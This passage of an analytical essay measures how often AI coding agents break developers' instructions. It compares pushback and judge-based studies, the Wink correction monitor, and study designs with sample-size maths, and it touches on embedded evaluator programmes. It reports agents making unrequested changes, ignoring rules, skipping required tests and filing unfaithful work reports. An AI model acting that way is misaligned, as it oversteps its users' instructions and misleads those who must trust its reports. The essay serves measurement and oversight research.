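Tang and colleagues' results suggest that most pushback doesn't follow a failure by the agent. They found 5.1 failures per 100 developer messages in command-line sessions. About 69% of those sessions came from SWE-chat, whose April version reported 41 instances of pushback per 100 turns. Some of the difference may arise because one failure can provoke several objections and because they discarded doubtful cases, but an eightfold gap is hard to explain unless much of the pushback is ordinary steering.

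That would fit the way people in SWE-chat work. Baumann and colleagues call the most common type of user an "expert nitpicker", who keeps the same goal throughout and makes precise corrections. A model judge also gave 87.5% of sessions a success rating of at least 50 out of 100.

Dissatisfaction is probably also rarer than pushback. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) examined user responses to false reports and found dissatisfaction in 40.28% of the messages, and in 17.90% of a comparison sample.

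SWE-chat may also leave out some of the worst sessions. Entire.io saves logs alongside commits, so a session can be missing if the user threw away everything the agent produced. Baumann and colleagues calculate that if such sessions made up 20% of the total and each scored zero, the average success rating would fall from 73.2 to 58.6. Nobody knows the real share. The collection also overrepresents one project, Entire.io's own repository, which accounts for about 16% of the sessions.

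### A random sample from Meta

The developers in both collections chose to publish their logs. Nanda, Khan and colleagues (2026) could avoid this selection in *Wink* because they work at Meta and had access to everyday use of its internal coding assistant. Of the studies of real sessions discussed here, theirs comes closest to a representative sample.

They randomly sampled 42,920 trajectories from five consecutive weeks. (The table of results has 42,807, a difference too small to matter.) A trajectory is a record of the user's messages and the agent's reasoning, actions and results. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each one contained any of four problems:

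| Problem | Share of trajectories |
|---|---|
| The agent did not follow instructions | 15.95% |
| It repeatedly failed to use its tools correctly | 14.02% |
| It made changes that the user hadn't requested | 6.62% |
| It got stuck in a loop | 5.21% |
| At least one of these | 29.2% |

Some trajectories had more than one problem. Between 16 and 23% therefore had a failure to follow instructions, an unrequested change, or both.

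The first category includes clear violations, such as an agent that read through the code itself when the user had told it to use a particular code-review tool in its thorough mode. But it also covers agents that explained too much, edited too much, left out key details or missed the user's intent. Some of these would count as misread intent in Tang and colleagues' study, so the share of trajectories in which the agent broke an explicit instruction is probably below 15.95%, unless the judge missed many such cases.

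Nanda and colleagues required a precision of at least 80%, so no more than a fifth of the flagged trajectories should be false alarms. If a fifth were, the judge would have found a real failure in 12.8% of trajectories. The paper doesn't report recall, the share of real failures that the judge catches, so the number of missed failures is unknown.

The judge's precision may also be lower in ordinary traffic. Its prompt used examples from real complaints, and the paper doesn't report whether the trajectories used to check its precision were typical. If they also came from complaints, real failures would be more common among them than in ordinary traffic, and a larger share of the judge's flags on the random sample would be false alarms.

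Nanda and colleagues' definition of a trajectory includes the conversation and the agent's actions but not the system prompt. The judge may therefore have missed some violations of standing rules, because it could not detect violations of rules that a team gave the agent only through the system prompt.

Even with these problems, 15.95% is the closest figure in these studies to a per-session violation rate for ordinary work, and it is compatible with fairly reliable agents. If 20 instructions applied in each session and violations were independent, an agent that followed each instruction 99.1% of the time would produce that rate. With only five applicable instructions, the figure would be 96.6%. If every session carried the same 15.95% risk, 82% of developers would see at least one such violation within ten sessions.

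Wink is a system for correcting agents as they work. Every few steps, a second model reads the session record and, if it finds a problem, inserts a correction that the user doesn't see. When an agent had strayed from the request and received a single correction, it recovered in 87.83% of cases, according to a model judge. McMillan had suggested a simpler version, hooks that repeat a rule during a session.

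That figure overstates the benefit, because some agents would have recovered anyway. Nanda and colleagues saw agents do so when a correction arrived late. They also ran a 15-day test with Wink on half of the traffic. Engineers intervened 4.2% less often per session with Wink, a small but real improvement.

### How the three counts compare

As estimates of how often agents break explicit instructions, the three studies err in different ways:

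| | Tang and colleagues | Baumann and colleagues | Nanda and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose sessions | Developers who published logs | Developers who published logs | Meta's developers, sampled at random |
| What counted | A failure that the developer objected to | Any correction, rejection or report of a failure | A model judge's verdict |
| Result | 0.30 broken constraints per session | Pushback after 45.7% of turns | Instructions not followed in 15.95% of trajectories |
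| What is missing | Violations nobody mentioned | Violations nobody mentioned, and abandoned sessions | Failures the judge missed, perhaps including broken standing rules |
| What is wrongly included | Some constraints nobody stated | Changes of mind and ordinary bugs | Misread intent, excessive explanation and false alarms |
| Likely error | Too low | Far too high | Unclear |

chrispicht's complaint about parallel agents would probably count in all three studies, because the user objected and the agent had read the rule aloud, so to speak, at the start of the session. But suppose an agent commits code without running the required tests and the user never finds out. That violation would be absent from the first two studies. It would appear in Meta's figures only if the judge could see the rule and noticed that the agent had broken it.

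Results from Meta may not apply elsewhere. Its developers work with proprietary tools, and its agent runs in a custom harness and can call more than a thousand of those tools. The published logs come from early adopters working in public repositories. We can't infer much from either source about a small company that uses an off-the-shelf agent on private code.

Tang and colleagues also found that 51.9% of sessions had a failure when the previous session in the same repository had one, compared with 33.6% when it did not. The two rates would be about equal if failures were independent from one session to the next, and they would be 100% and 0% if some repositories always had failures and the others never did. Real projects seem to lie between these extremes, nearer to independence. These figures cover every kind of failure, and part of the gap may come from some developers objecting more readily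 than others.

### Whether newer models do better

Tang and colleagues' trend line shows failures per developer message falling by about 0.12 between February 2025 and April 2026. Much of this decline could reflect a change in how people worked, because command-line sessions had fewer failures per message and became more common in the later months. A complete move from editors to the command line would lower the rate from 0.132 to 0.051 even if no agent improved, a drop equal to about two-thirds of the decline. The paper doesn't report the decline separately for the two settings.

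Broken constraints grew as a share of failures over the same months, both in editors and on the command line. Tang and colleagues suggest that training may reward working code more than obedience to a developer's constraints, because whether code works is easier to measure. That is plausible, but a growing share doesn't mean that agents broke more constraints. For example, if failures fell from 15 to 6 per 100 messages while the share involving a broken constraint rose from 30% to 50%, broken constraints would fall from 4.5 to 3 per 100 messages.

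On Reddit, by contrast, complaints about ignored instructions and abandoned plans fell as a share of the failures that Mittal and colleagues collected. Their category isn't identical to Tang and colleagues', though, and people who post complaints may differ from people who publish logs.

User pushback in SWE-chat stayed roughly level from January to September 2026, while the share of sessions in which the agent wrote nearly all the committed code rose from under 20% to over 50%. Users may have given better agents harder work and kept correcting them about as often. The pushback rate could also reflect users' habits more than the agents' behavior.

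Meta's data allow a comparison between two named models:

| Problem | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The agent failed to follow instructions | 18.69% | 13.19% |
| It changed things the user hadn't asked it to | 6.55% | 5.2% |
| It got stuck in a loop | 2.18% | 3.59% |
| It repeatedly misused its tools | 10.99% | 11.08% |

Opus 4.5 failed to follow instructions in about 29% fewer trajectories, a difference far too large to be due to chance. But Nanda and colleagues don't say how the model was chosen for each session. If developers chose it, they may have given the two models different kinds of work. Opus is also Anthropic's more expensive line, so the comparison can't separate the effect of a newer model from that of a more capable one. Both models now have several successors.

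Transluce has results for newer models but warns against comparing them, because each model worked on a different, non-random set of sessions. Sending every model the same recorded messages wouldn't solve this, because a user's messages respond to what the original agent did. For example, "don't commit yet" makes no sense to an agent that hasn't tried to commit.

In *SWE-WhatIf*, Kim, Wu and Kim (2026) tried to solve the problem with simulated users. Language models infer from each recorded session what the user wanted, what the user would accept and what prompted each request. The simulated user then responds to what the new agent does, and objects to an early commit only if the agent makes one. The researchers replayed 58 recorded sessions with five models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol.

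They scored each replay as

*s* × (*n*<sub>real</sub> + 1) / (*n*<sub>sim</sub> + 1),

where *s* is the share of the user's goals that the agent met, *n*<sub>real</sub> is the number of messages the real user sent after the opening request, and *n*<sub>sim</sub> is the number the simulated user sent. An agent that met every goal but needed five further messages where the real user had sent three would score 4/6, or 67%.

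This score is higher for agents that need less steering, but it doesn't measure how often they break instructions. The simulated users were also more demanding than the real ones. In 52.2% of a set of test replays, the simulated user asked for work that the real user had never requested. The method could still be useful for comparing how well models follow rules if the researchers scored each constraint separately.

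In a smaller part of the study, 16 people looked at replays of their own sessions with three different agents, and 14 of them then changed how they ranked the agents. People normally see only one agent attempt a given task, so their confident opinions about which model follows instructions best may change after a direct comparison.

Companies that run coding agents have enough recent data to count violations in far more sessions. In *Agentic Coding in the Wild*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Microsoft, analysed a sample of GitHub Copilot's traffic from June 2026. The sample covers 3.2 million users and 13 million sessions, more than 700 times as many sessions as SWE-chat contains. But the study describes the load that agents place on computing systems, not whether they follow users' instructions.

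## What study would show which reports are representative

Nobody has combined a random sample of ordinary coding sessions with a list of the rules in force in each one. Nanda and colleagues had a random sample, while the rules were known in the controlled experiments. A study with both could measure how often agents break clear rules in everyday work. Asking the developers in those sessions what they noticed and whether they complained could then show whose reports are typical.

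Asking developers without examining their sessions would be far cheaper, but the answers would be hard to trust, partly because developers can't report violations they missed. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed a survey of model use that Anthropic cited in its February 2026 risk report and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. Its reasons included the sample size, the framing, and earlier METR research showing how hard it is to get calibrated answers to similar surveys.

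### Choosing sessions and judging them

The researchers would first define the population, such as everyone, including business customers, who used Claude Code or Codex in a given month. They would then pick developers at random and ten random sessions from each. Random selection avoids the self-selection that affects forum posts and published logs. The sessions should be drawn from a list made when sessions start, because a list of commits would leave out sessions where the user threw all the work away.

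If every developer has the same chance of selection, someone who opens two sessions a week counts as much as someone who opens fifty. This works for estimating how many developers have a problem, but to estimate the share of all sessions with a violation, the researchers would have to give heavier users' sessions more weight.

Next, raters would list the rules in force before seeing what the agent did, because a rater who has seen a bad result may go looking for a rule it broke. They would take the rules from the system prompt, the instruction files the harness loaded and the user's messages, and mark each one as clear, vague or in conflict with another. Comparing the list with the project's own files would reveal rules that never reached the model. Instructions given during a session are harder to list in advance, since a message like "I told you not to commit" reveals what the agent did.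 Raters could read the user's messages one at a time and record each instruction before seeing the next message.

Other raters would then mark which rules applied. Voria and colleagues' scripts had to infer this from file types, but a person can read the session. The researchers need a convention for when a prohibition applies, such as counting it once per session if the work gave the agent a plausible reason to do the forbidden thing. Only the per-rule rate depends on this convention, so the study should report the per-session rate as well.

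Two raters would independently judge whether the model followed each applicable rule, without being told which model it was. In several benchmarks, the judge was also one of the models under test, and users who post complaints know which product they are complaining about. Raters could still recognize the model from strong hints such as a file called CLAUDE.md, so the researchers could ask them to guess the model afterwards and check whether those who guessed correctly were harsher or more lenient.

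The study should rate severity on a scale with concretely defined levels. In Tang and colleagues' study, even the two human experts gave the same severity label in only 71% of cases. A workable scale might distinguish a nuisance, such as a missing comment, from work the user had to redo and from damage that was hard to undo. Raters should separately record the harm the act could have done, because an agent that deletes a database with a good backup has done little damage but broken a serious rule.

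The study would also record the model that answered, its reasoning setting, and the versions of the harness and system prompt. SpecStory's exports, which supplied nearly three-quarters of Tang and colleagues' sessions, don't identify the model. With these details, researchers could have determined whether a rise in violations in spring 2026 began with a new model or with a bug in Claude Code.

### How many sessions it would take

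To measure a rate *p* to within a margin *d* at 95% confidence, a study needs about

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

independent sessions. For a rate near 15% and a margin of 2 percentage points, that is 1.96² × 0.15 × 0.85 / 0.02², or about 1,225.

Sessions from one developer aren't independent, because they share the same rules, habits and code. If each developer contributes *m* sessions and the correlation between them is ρ, the required number of sessions grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. With ten sessions each and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 2.8, and the study needs about 3,430 sessions from 343 developers.

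The correlation of 0.2 is an assumption, but Tang and colleagues' data partly support it. A failure was 18 percentage points more likely after a session with a failure than after one without, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.18 between neighbouring sessions in a repository. Sessions further apart may be less alike, and broken rules may cluster more than failures in general. The study would need about 1,780 sessions if the correlation were 0.05 and about 6,740 if it were 0.5, so it would be worth estimating the correlation in a small pilot first.

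Sampling one session from each of 1,225 developers would require fewer sessions, but it couldn't show whether the same developers encounter violations repeatedly, which is one of the main disputes.

Severe violations are rarer, so a study may not find any. If researchers see none in *n* independent sessions, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3/*n*, because at that rate the chance of seeing none is only 5%. With 3,000 sessions, the limit is about 1 in 1,000. A company whose developers run 1,000 sessions a week could still average about one severe violation a week.

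In Tang and colleagues' data, damage that is hard to reverse occurs in about 1 in 1,900 sessions. At that rate, a sample of 3,000 independent sessions would have a 20% chance of containing none. If severe violations cluster within developers as strongly as assumed above, 3,000 sessions provide only as much information as about 1,070 independent ones, which raises the upper limit to roughly 1 in 360. To measure these cases properly, researchers would need a much larger automated search, with people reviewing whatever it finds.

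### Correcting for the judge's errors

If a session takes half an hour to rate, two raters would need 3,430 hours for 3,430 sessions, about two years' work for one person. A model judge is much cheaper but makes mistakes, which researchers can correct for if they know two figures. Sensitivity is the share of sessions with a real violation that the judge flags. Specificity is the share of sessions without one that it leaves unflagged. Then

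true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose the judge flags 16% of sessions, with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95. The true rate is (0.16 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.11 / 0.75, or 14.7%. In 1,000 sessions, the judge would correctly flag 117 of the 147 sessions with a violation and wrongly flag 43 of the other 853.

The missed violations and false alarms nearly cancel in this example, but they needn't. All of these judges would flag 16% of sessions:

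| Sensitivity | Specificity | True rate |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 98% | 17.9% |
| 80% | 95% | 14.7% |
| 80% | 90% | 8.6% |
| 60% | 95% | 20.0% |

Specificity matters so much because most sessions have no violation. A judge with 90% specificity would flag one session in ten even if agents never broke a rule.

The correction also makes the estimate less precise, because dividing by 0.75 widens a margin of 2 points to about 2.7. Restoring the original margin would take about 2,300 independent sessions, or 6,400 with ten per developer. The judge's specificity is also an estimate. Checking the judge on 500 sessions without violations would measure its specificity to within about 1.9 points, and that uncertainty alone could shift the corrected rate by up to 2.2 points in either direction. So beyond a certain sample size, it is better to spend money on checking the judge than on drawing more sessions.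 The sessions used for checking should come from the same random sample, not from complaints.

### What each position predicts

People who disagree about how reliable agents are could commit to predictions before the study begins. The thresholds here are illustrative:

| Position | Prediction | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints are unrepresentative | Fewer than 2% of sessions contain a clear violation, and people who complain meet many more than others do | Violations in 10% or more of the sessions of developers who have never complained |
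| Failures are common but minor | At least 10% of sessions contain a violation, and almost none are severe | A rate below 2%, or severe violations in more than 1% of sessions |
| Failures are concentrated in certain rules or users | A few rules or developers account for most violations | Violations spread across rules and developers about as evenly as chance would spread them |
| Benchmarks measure something else | A model's benchmark score is a poor guide to how often it keeps rules in real sessions | Per-rule rates close to the benchmark scores, with the models in the same order |

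More than one position could be right. For example, violations could be minor and also fall mainly on a few developers. A violation rate of 5% would leave the first two positions undecided.

To test whether complaints are representative, the researchers would ask the developers, before showing them any results, whether they had ever complained and how often they thought the agent broke their rules. The researchers could then compare those estimates with the measured rates. They would also learn how much more likely people are to post after encountering a violation, a number missing from any estimate based on forum posts. If only one in ten of the 343 developers had complained, though, the violation rates of those who had complained and those who hadn't would have to differ by about 7 points to be distinguishable from chance. The researchers should therefore recruit extra people who have complained,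 and give them less weight when calculating the overall rate.

The ten sessions per developer make it possible to test for concentration. These are the expected results if 15% of sessions contain a violation:

| How violations are spread | Developers with none in ten sessions | Developers with five or more |
|---|---|---|
| Every session has the same 15% risk | 20% | 1% |
| Correlation of 0.2 within developers | 43% | 9% |
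| 15% of developers are affected every time | 85% | 15% |

The middle row assumes that developers' individual rates follow a beta distribution, a common choice for rates that vary between people. Among 343 developers, about 3 would have five or more affected sessions if the risk were the same for everyone, and about 30 would if the correlation were 0.2, a difference the study would easily detect. To find out whether particular rules are responsible, the researchers would check whether an agent that broke a rule in one session also broke it in the same developer's other sessions.

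The claim about benchmarks is the hardest to test. With four models, two rankings match exactly by chance one time in 24. A mismatch could also arise because developers give harder work to the models that score best. Assigning models to developers at random would remove that problem, but whoever runs the agents would have to cooperate.

### Analysing sessions without reading them

The companies that run the agents have the most sessions and already analyse their traffic for other purposes. In an Anthropic pilot programme, three outside research institutions designed their own studies of how people use Claude and ran them through Anthropic Insights, a tool meant to protect users' privacy. Captain Compliance's *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations* reports that one of the three, METR, used about 250,000 Claude Code conversations. That is some seventy times the 3,430 sessions needed here.

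Under the pilot's terms, no outside researcher saw a raw conversation, and all the computation stayed on Anthropic's servers. Outside raters therefore couldn't judge the sessions or check an AI judge's verdicts against the text. If the judge were Claude, it would be assessing its own work. Anthropic could give outside raters access by asking a few hundred randomly chosen users to share their sessions, although those who agreed might differ from those who refused.

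The researchers also received no user identifiers, so Anthropic would have to calculate how violations were spread across developers. The researchers had about 60 days for their analysis. A newer model could easily replace the one under study in that time, at the pace of releases in autumn 2026, so the study would have to be cheap enough to repeat.

Anthropic limited its right to review the findings to four grounds: users' privacy, information that could help people violate its usage policies, its own confidential information, and accuracy. Otherwise the partners could publish results that were inconvenient for the company. Those are good terms, but Anthropic might regard a violation rate from production traffic as confidential. Researchers should get permission to publish that number before anyone calculates it.

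The largest gap is among business customers, because the pilot covered only the Free, Pro and Max plans. Anthropic may have no sessions to sample from some businesses. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes a system that stores data in cloud infrastructure controlled entirely by the customer, and says eligible customers can use the model with zero data retention until that system is available. Companies with the strictest privacy requirements may well also have the strictest project rules.

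### What the embedded evaluators may examine

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. The arrangements announced so far don't cover cases where models break rules in customers' sessions.

Six METR employees have office space, company hardware and access to internal systems at Anthropic, but no access to customer data, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. METR might still be able to examine how Claude handles the rules that Anthropic's staff give it. Those staff are not typical customers, but their sessions would be real work.

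OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in November. Thezvi's blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the company as saying that the initial assessments focus on models "during training and internal use". METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce's work is the most relevant here because it will examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment evaluations, and could show whether OpenAI tests at all for models breaking users' rules. But the engagement lasts six weeks, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

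Several researchers told NPR that OpenAI's programme falls well short of the promised access (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Evaluators can't read the company's internal Slack messages, and those who may talk to employees are largely limited to people OpenAI has approved. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no standard yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

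Those restrictions would matter less for a study of broken rules, which depends more on session records than on conversations with staff. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out that outside evaluators of dangerous capabilities often have limited model access, information and time. Limited information would be the main obstacle here, since the researchers would barely need to use the model themselves.

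Even with access to customers' sessions, evaluators would need the freedom to publish. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic has since accepted that it can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and the company's practices, though it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may challenge publicly. Anthropic's newer evaluators have fewer rights, and those in the lowest of its three tiers need approval to publish.

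Both companies also choose their own evaluators. Anthropic's first was Faculty, part of the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic pays for this work directly and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. That rule seems particularly sensible for a study whose result competitors could use in their advertising.

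### Volunteers and employers

Volunteers can share complete sessions without waiting for an AI developer to cooperate. To limit selection bias, researchers could invite software developers at random and have those who accept log every session for the next month, so that they decide whether to share before they know how the sessions will go. Many would still refuse, and some would need their employer's permission because logs can contain passwords or private code. Existing collections of shared logs also cover few models. In SWE-chat, Claude models produced 94.9% of the responses whose model is recorded, which Tang and colleagues considered too little variety for a comparison.

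Large employers are probably in the best position to run the whole study. They can obtain the sessions, instruction files and harness settings, and they can ask their staff what they noticed. Meta already has some of the tools, since Nanda and colleagues ran their classifiers on about 8,000 trajectories a day, more than twice the total number of sessions this study needs. Most employers also have less reason than an AI developer to want a flattering result, although Meta develops its own models.

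Employees may work differently during the study if they fear that managers will use their sessions to judge them. An outside team could hold the names and give the employer only totals. One company's results would still reflect its own tools and engineers, so several companies of different sizes would need to follow the same protocol. Together they could cover the business sessions that AI developers can't see. A company choosing between two agents could also assign them to its engineers at random for a month, and the purchase would give it a reason to pay for the raters.
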